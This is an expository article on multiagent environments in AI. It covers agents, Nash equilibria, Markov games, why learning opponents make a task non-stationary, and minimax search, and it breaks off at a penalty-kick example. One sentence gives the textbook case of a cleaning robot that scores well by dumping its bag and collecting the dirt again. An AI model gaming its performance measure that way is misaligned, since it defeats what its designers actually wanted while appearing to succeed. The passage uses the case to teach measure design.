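# Single-agent and multiagent environments, and why other agents make a task non-stationary

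## When an environment contains another agent: crosswords, chess and driving

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an objective. Its environment is everything outside it that determines what it perceives and how well it does. Some environments contain only objects, such as a grid of empty squares or a dirty floor. Others contain other agents, and researchers call an environment multiagent when at least one of those agents has an objective that depends on what the first agent does. The distinction matters because other agents can respond to the first agent's actions. The correct letters in a crossword stay the same whatever the solver tries, but the value of a chess move depends on the opponent's reply, and if the agents are still learning, their replies may change over time. The study of multiagent environments draws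 on game theory, the mathematics of interacting decision-makers, and on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and reward. It matters in practice wherever automated systems interact, including on roads, in markets and in shared software.

### Agents, policies and equilibrium

The definition of an agent is deliberately broad. *Agents Situated in Environments*, by Poole and Mackworth, counts a thermostat as an agent because it senses the world, switches a heater on or off, and has a built-in preference for a pleasant temperature. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), starts from a similarly wide definition. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of the third edition, they remark that one could even describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2", but that this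 would not help anyone understand calculators. They treat agency as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

A performance measure is a rule, usually the designer's, for scoring the sequence of states that the environment passes through. It scores the world and not the agent's opinion of itself, because an agent that graded itself could reach a perfect score by self-deception. Even so the choice is delicate. A cleaning robot with a score for dirt collected can do very well by emptying its bag on the floor and starting again. In reinforcement learning the measure typically reaches the agent in instalments, as a number called the reward after each step. The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one game or one taxi trip. If later rewards count for less, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks them:

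G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Vlassis (2003), in *A Concise Introduction to Multiagent Systems and Distributed AI*, instead writes it as a function that takes everything the agent has perceived and done so far and returns a single next action. Simpler agents, which he calls reflex agents, use only the latest perception. A policy with probabilities is more useful when other agents are present, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

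When several agents are present, the return a policy earns depends on the other agents' policies. Suppose two drivers, A and B, reach the last parking space at the same moment, and each can go or yield. Their returns are written in pairs, with A's first, and the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −9, −9 | 1, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

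A best response is the policy that gives an agent the highest average reward, given the other agents' policies. A's best response is to go if B always yields and to yield if B always goes. If B goes with probability p, going gives A an average reward of (1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p, while yielding gives 0, so A should go when p is below 0.1 and yield when it is above. A therefore has no best policy until B's policy is specified.

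A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. If Uᵢ is agent i's expected return, πᵢ its policy and π₋ᵢ everyone else's policies, then Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′. The parking game has three such equilibria: A goes and B yields, B goes and A yields, or each independently goes with probability one in ten. In the third, the drivers collide in one meeting out of a hundred, leave the space empty in eighty-one, and earn an average of zero each. Taking turns would earn them an average of half a point each. An equilibrium guarantees only that no agent gains by changing its policy alone. It can be a poor outcome for everybody, and the definition does not determine which equilibrium the drivers will reach, if any.

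The parking game is a mixed-motive interaction because both drivers want to avoid the crash, but each wants the space. In a zero-sum interaction, the agents' interests are opposed and their returns always add up to zero, as in chess when a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In a common-interest interaction, all the agents have the same return. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Multiagent Framework*, treat these two as extremes and place most real interactions in between. For example, the owners of two neighbouring shops both want a clean street, compete for customers, and are indifferent to much of what happens in each other's shops. Many writers call the shared-return case "cooperative", but Vlassis notes in a footnote that game theorists reserve that word for players who can communicate freely and enforce agreements before they act.

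### Where the textbook places the three tasks

Russell and Norvig classify task environments, each of which consists of a performance measure, the agent's surroundings, and its means of sensing and acting. The entries below for crosswords, chess and taxi driving come from the third-edition chapter *Intelligent Agents*.

| Question | Crossword | Chess with a clock | Taxi driving |
|---|---|---|---|
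| Do the sensors give the complete state? | Fully observable | Fully observable | Partially observable |
| Is there another agent? | Single-agent | Multiagent | Multiagent |
| Do the current state and the action taken fix the next state? | Deterministic | Deterministic | Stochastic |
| Can a decision now affect later ones? | Sequential | Sequential | Sequential |
| Can the world change while the agent deliberates? | Static | Semidynamic | Dynamic |
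| Do states, time and actions come in distinct steps? | Discrete | Discrete | Continuous |

A seventh distinction, between known and unknown environments, depends on whether the agent or its designer already knows the rules that govern outcomes. Russell and Norvig leave it out of their table because it describes what the agent or designer knows rather than the environment itself.

Chess is "semidynamic" only because of the clock. The position doesn't change while a player thinks, but the player's score suffers as time runs down. Without the clock, chess is static and differs from a crossword only in the row about agents. The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) listed five properties, none of which counted agents, so a crossword and a clockless game of chess would have come out identical until that row was added.

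In the American fourth edition (April 2020), Russell and Norvig's example of a single-agent environment is "an agent solving a crossword puzzle by itself", and the third edition has the same wording. The Global Edition (2021) seems to use sudoku instead. Alex's *Task Environments*, a set of online reading notes, gives sudoku as the example, and its page numbers match the Global Edition's contents list, although the notes' summary of the comparison table still lists the crossword. The choice of puzzle doesn't affect the argument.

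### When to treat something as an agent

Crosswords and chess are easy to classify, but driving is harder. Russell and Norvig give the example of a taxi driver A, who could treat another vehicle B as an agent or as an object obeying the laws of physics, like waves at a beach or leaves in the wind. In both the third and fourth editions, their answer depends on whether B's behaviour is "best described as maximizing a performance measure" whose value depends on what A does. A chess opponent counts as an agent because B's measure goes up exactly as A's goes down. A blowing leaf does not, since it maximises nothing. A stranger doing a separate crossword on the same train is pursuing a goal, but still fails the test because A's behaviour doesn't affect how well the stranger does.

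The test depends largely on the words "best described". A thermostat in a room where A keeps opening the window can be described as maximising comfort, which depends on A's behaviour. But the rule "heat when the room is cold" predicts the thermostat's behaviour just as well, so describing its objectives adds nothing. Russell and Norvig use similar reasoning to classify medical diagnosis as single-agent, because modelling a disease as an agent isn't useful, though they admit that recalcitrant patients and sceptical staff could make the task partly multiagent. Because the test is about how useful a description is, two competent designers could apply it to the same object and disagree.

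In *Multiagent Framework*, Poole and Mackworth define "nature" as a special agent that has no preferences and does not act strategically, but just acts, perhaps at random. Acting strategically means choosing based on one's goals or utilities, and any agent that does not do so also counts as part of nature. An agent's environment consists of nature and the other agents. Poole and Mackworth advise that a strategic agent should not treat other strategic agents as part of nature, because it would lose the chance to coordinate and negotiate with them.

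Elsewhere, *Agent Design Space* allows an agent to reason as if it were alone when there are no other agents, or when the others will not change what they do in response to its actions. This exception depends on whether B responds to A, whereas Russell and Norvig ask whether B has a purpose that involves A. The answer to both questions is yes for a chess grandmaster and no for a gust of wind.

### Hard cases

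A crossword's setter presumably wanted solvers to struggle and then succeed. That objective depends on the solver, so the setter is an agent by Russell and Norvig's test. But solving the crossword is still a single-agent task, because the setter has finished acting and cannot respond to the solver's entries. Knowing the setter's habits can help with a devious clue, in the same way as knowing any other fixed fact about the puzzle. The task becomes multiagent if the period under study is long enough for the setter to respond, as when a newspaper setter reads complaints and makes next week's puzzle easier. Russell and Norvig make a related observation about chess tournaments, where each game can count as a separate episode although the moves within a game are tightly linked.

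When two people race to finish the same crossword, the squares and clues are unchanged and neither solver can touch the other's grid. But each one's success depends on the other's speed, so the race is a multiagent environment in the textbook's sense. Whether it calls for different behaviour depends on the rules. If solvers can vary only their effort, working as hard as possible is the best response to any rival, and a solitary agent would have found the same solution. If wrong letters carry a penalty, each solver has to decide how long to spend checking, and that decision should differ against a fast rival and a slow one.

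A chess program that never changes raises the opposite problem. It selects moves that improve its chance of winning, at A's expense, so it is an agent by Russell and Norvig's test. It is less clear whether Poole and Mackworth's exception applies. The program's moves change in response to A's moves, but its policy stays fixed, so in a given position it always picks its reply by the same rule or with the same probabilities. A player who meets only this program can therefore treat it as part of the environment. The player faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting in a stationary environment, and does not need the Markov game, which extends that model to several agents.

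Which description is better then depends on what A knows. After a single game, the most useful assumption A can make is that the program plays to win, which also predicts its replies in positions A has never seen. After ten thousand games, a catalogue of the program's blunders may be more useful, though it stops being reliable once the program is updated. Russell and Norvig pointed out in 1995 that a designer who builds a chess program for one opponent can exploit that opponent's weaknesses, but the result will not be a good program for play in general.

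Within a single journey, A may be able to treat another car as an object at one moment and need to treat it as an agent the next. A parked car is an obstacle. A car cruising well ahead on an empty motorway is close to one, since A needs to know little beyond its speed and position. When a car brakes just in front, A can respond by reflex, braking when the brake lights come on. These approaches fail at a junction where two lanes merge, because whether the other driver leaves a gap may depend on whether A signals, hesitates or pushes in, and A cannot see what the other driver is thinking. Russell and Norvig call driving partially cooperative, because avoiding collisions benefits everyone, and partially competitive, because only one car fits in a parking space.

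Treating the other car as a moving object is often safe, but it limits what an agent can do. In *Agent Design Space*, Poole and Mackworth imagine automated vehicles travelling in a highway convoy one centimetre apart, where today's drivers would leave three vehicle lengths. The convoy cuts wind drag and fits far more vehicles on the road. They argue that it is also safer, because if one vehicle brakes hard, the one behind hits it while both are moving at almost the same speed. A car could not join such a convoy if it treated its neighbours only as moving objects. Poole and Mackworth also consider children who set out to trick a delivery robot. A robot that models those children as random obstacles will presumably keep falling for the trick.

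The last hard case is a taxi's passenger. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig note that the performance measure itself may be unknown. A driver does not usually know whether a new passenger prefers a fast ride or a leisurely one, and a virtual assistant does not at first know its owner's tastes. The agent learns the measure by dealing with the person, so they conclude that one must view the environment as multiagent. The passenger passes their test, since the passenger's comfort depends on how the taxi drives. Unusually, the agent and the passenger may have the same interest, but only the passenger knows what it is. Russell and Norvig's example is a taxi that sounds its horn continuously to warn pedestrians. People cover their ears, swear, and possibly cut the wires, and each of these reactions is evidence about what people want.

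An agent that serves a user may not necessarily be in a multiagent environment. If the user filled in a questionnaire last year and hasn't responded since, the agent is working from a fixed document, much like a crossword solver. The multiagent view becomes useful once the user reacts to the agent, whether by correcting it, exaggerating a complaint to make a point, or giving up on it.

### Dynamic, stochastic and non-stationary

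The terms "dynamic", "stochastic" and "non-stationary" cause confusion in this field, partly because authors define them differently. In Russell and Norvig's usage, an environment is dynamic if it can change while the agent is deliberating. It is stochastic if its outcomes are random with stated probabilities, and non-stationary if those probabilities change over time, so that experience that was accurate when the agent gathered it can later mislead the agent.

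An environment can have one of these properties without the others. Backgammon is stochastic because of the dice, but the board doesn't change while a player thinks, and the odds of each roll stay the same. Traffic is dynamic, and would be even if every car followed a published timetable. An environment can also be non-stationary without containing another agent. In *Intelligent Agents*, a robot picks parts off a conveyor belt and normally judges each on its own. The parts have no objectives, so they aren't agents, but the proportion of bad ones changes when a large defective batch arrives. The robot should notice this change from several observations and adjust.

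Vlassis conflates two of the ideas. He uses "static" to mean time-invariant and "dynamic" to mean nonstationary, then writes that the mere presence of several agents makes the environment appear dynamic to each. The unchanging chess program is a counterexample under Russell and Norvig's definitions, because the game has an opponent but is static without a clock, and it is also stationary for the program's opponent. Vlassis's next example, of agents that learn at the same time, is stronger. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) define "dynamic" differently, as changed by processes other than the agent's own actions, which makes chess dynamic even without a clock because the opponent moves pieces.

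"Deterministic" has had a similar history. The rules of chess leave nothing to chance, but a player who has just moved cannot know what the board will look like at their next turn. In the first edition, Russell and Norvig still called chess deterministic, by letting the next state depend on the actions of all the agents. *Environment types*, a teaching slide from 2005, instead uses "strategic" for environments that are deterministic except for what other agents do. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig dropped that term and told readers to ignore uncertainty that comes purely from other agents, and in the fourth they refer to the action of the "agent(s)". The older label had the advantage of making clear that the player's uncertainty is real and comes from another agent's choice rather than from chance.

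The kind of uncertainty another agent creates depends on its policy. In the parking game, if driver B goes one time in twenty, A faces a stochastic but stationary problem. Going gains A half a point on average, and A can learn this from a long record of past meetings. Suppose B then learns, from encounters with more timid drivers elsewhere, that boldness works, and begins to go one time in five. The car park, the rules and the returns in the table have not changed, but A now loses a full point on average by going. If A relies on its old record, which was accurate when A compiled it, A will still go.

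## How another agent's policy becomes part of the problem

In the car park, A's record of past meetings reflected both the payoffs, which stayed the same, and B's policy, which changed. A had no reason to separate the two while B was predictable. To see exactly how B's policy enters A's problem, we can write down the standard model of one agent, extend it to several, and then work out what one of them would experience.

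### Markov decision processes and Markov games

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, usually with later rewards discounted by γ. Littman (1994) notes in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that one can also read γ as the probability that the game continues after each move.

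The model rests on two assumptions. One is the Markov property: the current state and action contain everything relevant to predicting what comes next, so the agent gains nothing by remembering how it got there. The other is stationarity, which means that the probabilities are the same at all times. If Tₜ is the transition function at time t, a stationary process satisfies

Tₜ(s′ | s, a) = Tᵤ(s′ | s, a)

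for all times t and u, all states s and s′, and every action a. The probabilities of each reward must be constant in the same way. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, express this as an equation in which the same action in the same state brings the same reward at any two times. Where rewards are random, only their probabilities have to match.

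The Markov and stationarity assumptions can fail separately. Suppose a ferry's chance of sailing on time falls each winter by a published amount. Yesterday's sailing has no effect on today's, so the process has the Markov property, but it isn't stationary because the probabilities depend on the date. Now suppose a ticket machine with no display jams on every third coin. Its rule never changes, but a customer who sees only the machine can't predict a jam without knowing how many coins went in earlier. Writers on multiagent learning often conflate the two assumptions. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes the Markov property as "denoting a stationary environment", and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) attributes non-stationarity to "breaking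 the Markov assumption". The distinction matters because another agent's behaviour can change over time, like the ferry's, or follow a fixed rule that depends on unseen history, like the ticket machine's.

When both assumptions hold, the agent's task is well defined. As Littman explains, every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy, which no other policy beats from any state. At least one optimal policy is also deterministic and never changes. The agent can therefore look for a fixed table that lists an action for each state, and what it learned earlier remains valid.

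A Markov game extends the model to n agents, each with its own set of actions and its own reward function. The next state and the rewards depend on every agent's action, so the transition function becomes T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) and agent i's reward becomes rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). A Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process when there is only one agent, and to a table of payoffs like the one for the parking space when there is only one state.

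Agents Lab's *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* traces the model to Lloyd Shapley, who defined it in 1953 as a "stochastic game", the name game theorists still prefer. Researchers often credit it to Littman, who writes in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that the 1994 paper introduced an existing model from game theory to artificial intelligence.

Littman points out that the guarantee of an optimal policy does not carry over to many Markov games, because a policy's performance depends on the opponent, as in the parking game. Agents Lab therefore criticises researchers who write only that each agent maximises its own expected return, since nobody can use that statement to check whether a proposed policy solves the problem.

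### What one agent sees

Consider agent i in a Markov game, choosing at the same moment as the others. It picks aᵢ without knowing the others' actions, written together as a₋ᵢ. In state s they choose that combination with probability π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s). To find its chance of reaching s′, agent i can take each combination in turn, find the chance of s′ if the others do that, multiply by the probability that they do, and add up the results:

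Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

The same reasoning gives its average reward:

Rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

Both sums run over every combination a₋ᵢ. The left-hand sides are the transition and reward functions of an ordinary one-agent problem. The other agents no longer appear in these functions, but their policies are inside both sums on the right.

Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, calls the result an induced Markov decision process and proves that it is exact if the other agents keep their policies fixed during an episode and base them only on the current state. Whatever policy agent i follows, each sequence of states and its own actions then has the same probability in the induced process as in the full game, and agent i has the same expected return in both. An agent that observed only the states and its own actions could not tell whether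 the uncertainty came from another agent or from randomness in the environment.

An invented example shows the sums at work. Cars A and B arrive at opposite ends of a narrow bridge, and each driver can go or wait. If A goes and B yields, A crosses and gains 10. If A goes and B does not yield, they meet in the middle, and A loses 20 in time and temper. Waiting earns A nothing. Let q be the probability that B yields. A's chance of getting across by going is then q, and its average reward is

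10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20

Going therefore pays only if q is above 2/3. If q is 0.9, going is worth 7 per crossing.

If q stays at 0.9 permanently, B is like the chess program that never changes, and A faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues say more generally that single-agent learning algorithms suffice when the opponents aren't learning. B need not be one person. The calculation is the same if A meets a different driver every morning and nine in ten local drivers yield.

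### When the other driver's policy drifts

Suppose that q falls from 0.9 to 0.5, perhaps because B is now in a hurry. The bridge and the payoffs are the same as before, so T and r in the full game have not changed. But A's chance of crossing has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, and the value of going has dropped from 7 to −5. A's induced problem is therefore non-stationary, although the game is stationary. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect in terms of return. An agent's expected return can change while the game and the agent's own policy stay the same.

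Let D be the largest change, in any state, in the probability of any set of actions by the others. Malenfant shows that this change can shift agent i's average reward for an action by at most 2D times the largest possible reward or penalty. At the bridge, D is 0.4 and the largest reward or penalty is 20, so the limit is 16, and the actual shift is 12. When several agents act independently, D is at most the sum of their individual changes, so ten drivers who each become slightly less patient could together affect A as much as one driver who changes a lot. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) similarly warn in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that adding agents can make the environment more non-stationary, since each is another changing part of it to adapt to.

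A does not observe q, so it has to discover the change from its own rewards. A common kind of learner keeps an estimate V of what going is worth. After each try with reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

V ← V + α(r − V)

If the step size α is 0.1 and V is 7 when q falls to 0.5, the estimate after n more tries at going is on average −5 + 12 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.17 after eight tries and −0.35 after nine. A therefore needs about nine tries before its estimate for going falls below the value of waiting, and at an average loss of 5 per try, it loses 45 in total. Single runs vary a good deal by chance. Three refusals in a row would take the estimate from 7 to just below zero, and at the new q that happens one time in eight.

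The table shows how the cost of this delay depends on the step size, if A keeps going until the average estimate turns negative.

| How A updates its estimate | Tries needed | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.3 | 3 | 15 |
| Step size 0.1 | 9 | 45 |
| Step size 0.01 | 88 | 440 |
| Plain average of all tries, 100 of them made before the change | 141 | 705 |

The plain average does worst, although it has the strongest theoretical support in a stationary world. It is equivalent to a step size of 1/k on the kth try. Albrecht and colleagues explain that steps which shrink in this way satisfy the conditions under which standard methods provably converge to the right values, while a constant step size does not. The proof depends on giving each new experience less weight than the one before, which is sensible if the right values are fixed but makes the estimate slow to adjust if they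 have changed. A large step size, however, makes the estimate sensitive to single events. With α at 0.3, one refusal by a driver who still yields nine times in ten lowers A's estimate from 7 to −1.1.

A can also stop learning. Once its estimated reward for going is negative, A waits, and waiting always earns 0, so its rewards no longer provide any information about B. If B leaves the new job and q returns to 0.9, A will keep waiting even though going would earn an average of 7 per crossing. The usual precaution is to take an action at random now and then. While q is 0.5, A loses an average of 5 each time it tries going, but it can never safely stop trying because q may change later.

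How quickly an agent's experience becomes outdated depends on how quickly the other agents learn. Malenfant studied patterns of behaviour that appear in most of an agent's successful episodes, such as finding a key before reaching a door. If each update changes the other agent's policy by no more than a fixed multiple of its learning rate, a pattern that starts out common enough is guaranteed to stay common for a minimum number of episodes, which is inversely proportional to that rate. In a small two-player corridor game, the measured lifetimes followed this inverse relationship almost perfectly. The guarantee is weaker when success is rare, because the same change in policy can then affect a larger share of the successes. A pattern can also outlast the guaranteed minimum, and may last forever if the other agent stops changing.

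### When the other driver responds

So far B has changed for reasons unrelated to A. The problem changes if B reacts to A's earlier actions, even by a very simple rule. Suppose B takes turns, yielding if A waited last time but not if A went. A then loses 20 at every crossing after the first if it always goes, earns 0 if it always waits, and earns 10 every other time if it alternates, an average of 5. Like the ticket machine, B follows a constant rule, but the rule depends on A's previous action, so B looks erratic if A's state contains only "at the bridge". When A adds its previous action to the state, the problem becomes a Markov decision process with two states, and alternating is easy to find.

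Tit-for-tat is a strategy for repeated games that cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues similarly class it as stationary because it depends on past actions and not on which round it is. An opponent can therefore react to everything an agent does without making the agent's problem non-stationary, provided that the agent remembers enough past actions.

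A driver who learns is harder to deal with. Suppose B notices that some cars always go, and learns to yield to them because meeting them on the bridge is unpleasant. q starts at 0.5, rises by 0.1 each time A goes, up to a maximum of 0.9, and falls by 0.1 each time A waits, down to a minimum of 0.1.

If A always goes, its average rewards are −5, −2, 1, 4 and then 7 at every later crossing, so its total is negative until the fifth crossing and positive from then on. If A always waits, it earns nothing, and B becomes steadily bolder. Suppose instead that A alternates between going and waiting to compare the two actions fairly. Each time A goes, q rises to 0.6, and each time it waits, q falls back to 0.5, so q is always 0.5 when A goes. A records an average of −5 for going and 0 for waiting, and concludes that it should wait, although a driver who always went would soon be earning an average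 of 7 per crossing.

The alternating driver's figures are correct but misleading. Going earns an immediate reward and changes how B will behave next time, but A records only the immediate reward as a result of going. The change in B's behavior affects later crossings, and A undoes it the next time it waits. A therefore has to compare whole policies instead of single actions, and its choice depends on how much it values future rewards. Always going from the start has a total discounted reward of about 43 with a discount factor of 0.9, but about −4.4 with a discount factor of 0.5, in which case A does better to wait.

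Judging a policy in hindsight is no more reliable. Regret, a standard measure of a learner's performance, is how much more the learner would have earned by sticking to the best single choice. Suppose driver A has always waited, so q has fallen to 0.1. Given what B did at recent crossings, going would have lost A an average of 17 each time, so A seems to have no regret. But B behaved that way only because A kept waiting. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that the usual definition of regret is inadequate against opponents who adapt, and that researchers have proposed several variations.

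*The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) gives formal conditions under which the environment stops being Markovian for an agent that learns alongside other learning agents without communicating with them. It introduces several ideas, including "divergent learning paths" and the observability of the effects of others' actions. The bridge example illustrates the difficulty. One driver A has gone at the last four crossings, and another has waited at the last four. The first now faces a B who yields nine times in ten, and the second faces a B who yields one time in ten. Both drivers see the same bridge and the same car opposite, so only the history distinguishes their situations.

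If A is also learning, its adjustments alter B's problem while B's adjustments alter A's, and the two may chase each other in cycles.

### Non-stationarity with and without other agents

The common claim that other agents make a task non-stationary refers to agents that adapt. *Independent learning in stochastic games*, by Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, calls the framework of classical reinforcement learning "inappropriate for multiagent learning" because it assumes a stationary environment and ignores other agents' ability to adapt. Littman made much the same complaint in 1994. Neither criticism applies to a fixed opponent, such as the unchanging chess program or the driver with a constant q.

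Even agents that can learn may leave the problem stationary. If both drivers have settled into a Nash equilibrium and neither is changing its policy, each faces a fixed Markov decision process and is already playing a best response to it. A learning agent may also change its policy in ways that don't matter. For example, B might start stopping ten metres further back from the bridge without altering A's chance of crossing or A's reward. A change in π₋ᵢ matters only if it affects the sums. In a crossword race, a rival who gets faster changes a solver's chance of winning but doesn't change what happens when the solver writes in a letter, so the rewards are non-stationary while the transitions within the grid stay stationary.

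The conveyor belt with its defective batch was non-stationary with no other agent present, and driving becomes non-stationary when a car's brakes wear out. Maisonhaute and colleagues remark that non-stationarity caused by other learners is not quite the same as that caused by the environment itself, but the difference is hard to find in the definition. If ice on the bridge reduced A's chance of a clean crossing from 0.9 to 0.5 with the same payoffs, A's estimate would go wrong in the same way and take the same nine tries to turn negative. Whether the change depends on A's past actions doesn't distinguish the two either, because a driver who brakes hard wears the brakes out faster.

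When another agent causes the change, its goals help explain it. B learns to yield to avoid a confrontation, and knowing this helps A predict how B will respond to something new, as it would in chess. Knowing about brake pads similarly helps A predict how brakes will behave, but B, unlike brake pads, can also adjust to A's plans and try to anticipate them.

A learner's own behaviour can also make its target move. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe this in methods that estimate the value of the policy the learner is currently following, including its random experiments. A path beside a cliff is dangerous for a robot that takes a random step one time in ten, so the robot learns a low value for walking there. As the robot experiments less, the path becomes safer for it, and the correct value rises. The environment is stationary by the formal definition, because the cliff, the path and the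 consequences of each step have not changed. Only the value the robot is trying to estimate has changed. A method that estimates the value of the best policy instead, such as Q-learning, has a fixed target in the same setting, even while the robot is experimenting.

### Putting the other agents into the state

Whether a problem is stationary also depends on what the state includes. If the state is only the bridge, the driver who learns to yield makes A's problem depend on history. But q can take only nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9. If A includes q in the state, the problem has nine states, with fixed transition probabilities and rewards. The discounted totals of 43 and −4.4 come from solving that problem.

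The same approach works in principle for any learning agent. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe an opponent by a function that maps its past observations to its current policy. A learning algorithm is one such function, so an opponent whose policy changes every day may be following a fixed learning rule. If the state includes everything that rule depends on, including the opponent's tallies, memories or neural network weights, the whole system evolves with fixed probabilities.

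A usually can't see those things. Malenfant states that the other agents' memory, and any learning they do within an episode, must be added to the state, and warns that the resulting model may have parts the agent can't observe. At the bridge, A sees a car but not the value of q. Access to the opponent's internals would not necessarily help. Lin and colleagues point out that modern agents store their policies in neural networks with millions of parameters, which another agent has no practical way to interpret.

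An enlarged state is also less useful for learning, even if A can observe all of it. Experience helps when situations recur, because what happened last time is evidence about this time. Nine versions of the bridge will each recur. But if B's policy depended on just a thousand numbers, each with two possible values, there would be more than 10³⁰⁰ versions, and A would almost never see the same one twice. Adding the date and time to the state is the extreme case. It makes any drifting process stationary, since each moment then has its own fixed probabilities, but no moment recurs, so A learns nothing from the past about the future.

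A might try to infer B's hidden state from its behaviour. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe a general form of this, in which an agent assigns a probability to each rule its opponent might be using and updates those probabilities as it observes more. This works well for a short list of simple rules, such as taking turns or always yielding, if the true rule is on the list. Lin and colleagues identify two reasons it is hard when every agent is learning. The data come from policies that have since changed, and B may be modelling A at the same time, so A has to consider what B thinks A will do, then what B thinks A thinks, and so on.

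There is also evidence that agents with enough memory to infer such things don't always learn to do so. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports a case study in which agents that learned together developed brittle conventions, which failed with partners that did not adapt. When the task required it, the same models learned to base their behaviour on what they observed. The researchers therefore attribute the failure to the design of the test tasks, which agents could solve by convention alone, rather than to a basic limit of the models.

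A smaller change of description often helps. Instead of recording only what going earned, A can record what it earned when B yielded and what it earned when B did not. Those two figures, 10 and −20, stay correct however B's policy changes. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the benefit with rock-paper-scissors. A player who wins once with rock and then loses once with rock may conclude that rock is worth nothing on average, while a player who also records the opponent's action learns that rock beats scissors and loses to paper. Several methods for coping with other learners start by separating the results this way. A still has to choose without knowing what B will do next, but q is the only thing left to estimate. If A can see whether B pulls forward, it can update that estimate even while it waits.

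## Opponents with opposed interests: planning for the worst reply

A crossword solver looks for one filling in which every entry fits its clue and agrees with the entries that cross it. The solver can try a word, find a clash and rub it out, and only the final grid matters. A chess player needs an answer to every reply the opponent might make, then an answer to every reply to that answer, and so on until the game ends. A single list of moves isn't enough, because the opponent's first reply may make the second move on the list useless.

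This also makes a chess plan much harder to check than a finished crossword, which anyone can go through entry by entry. A chess opponent has roughly 35 legal moves each turn on average, so a plan that covers only the next four replies has to handle 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences of them.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Minimax is the standard way to find such a plan when the two players' interests are opposed. It starts from the ends of the game, where the rules fix the score, and works backwards. If V(s) is the value of position s to the player, then:

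- if the game is over at s, V(s) is the final score
- if the player is to move, V(s) is the highest value among the positions the player can reach
- if the opponent is to move, V(s) is the lowest value among the positions the opponent can reach

Suppose a player can move a knight or a bishop, the opponent then has two replies, and the game ends with these scores for the player.

| | First reply | Second reply | Worst case | Average if replies are random |
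|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knight** | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| **Bishop** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

The bishop is the better move against a hostile opponent, yielding 4 points to the knight's 3, but the knight is better against an opponent who picks replies at random, averaging 6 points to the bishop's 4.5. *Multiagent Framework* warns against treating a strategic agent as part of nature. Here that mistake loses a point, because the player moves the knight hoping for a 9 that a hostile opponent will never allow. Treating a random opponent as hostile loses 1.5 points on average. If the opponent finds the more damaging reply with probability p, the knight is worth 9 − 6p and the bishop 5 − p, so the knight is better whenever p is below 0.8.

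Minimax examines every line of play, so a search d turns deep with b moves at each turn reaches bᵈ final positions. Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer while skipping lines that cannot affect it. It tracks alpha, the score the player can already be sure of, and beta, the score the opponent can already hold the player to. When alpha equals or exceeds beta, the search abandons the current position.

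In the small tree, suppose the search examines the bishop move first. The replies score 5 and 4, so the move is worth 4, and alpha becomes 4. The search then turns to the knight move and examines the reply worth 3. The opponent can now hold the player to 3 or less after the knight move, so beta is 3. Because beta is below alpha, the search skips the other reply, which is worth 9. If the search had started with the knight, it would have had to examine all four endings, because neither of the bishop's scores is low enough to rule that move out early.

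The saving therefore depends on looking at good moves first. With perfect ordering and an even depth, alpha-beta examines 2bᵈᐟ² − 1 final positions instead of bᵈ, so a program can search about twice as deep with the same effort. For 35 moves and eight turns, the number falls from about 2.25 trillion to about 3 million. Version 18 of the chess program Stockfish can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. At that speed, the full search would take about 75 minutes, and the search with perfect ordering would take less than a hundredth of a second. Real programs fall between these two extremes because they have to guess which moves are good.

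No program can search chess to the end, so programs stop at some depth and estimate the value of the positions they have reached. The result is guaranteed only if those estimates are right. Programs still use this method. One entrant in Gomocup (2026), a tournament for programs that play five-in-a-row games, combines alpha-beta search with a traditional evaluation table.

### When both sides move at once

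In chess, a player with a perfect plan could publish it and lose nothing, because the plan already allows for every reply. That changes when players move at the same moment or hide information from each other. Take a penalty kick, with invented chances of a goal:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick left** | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Kick right** | 0.9 | 0.6 |

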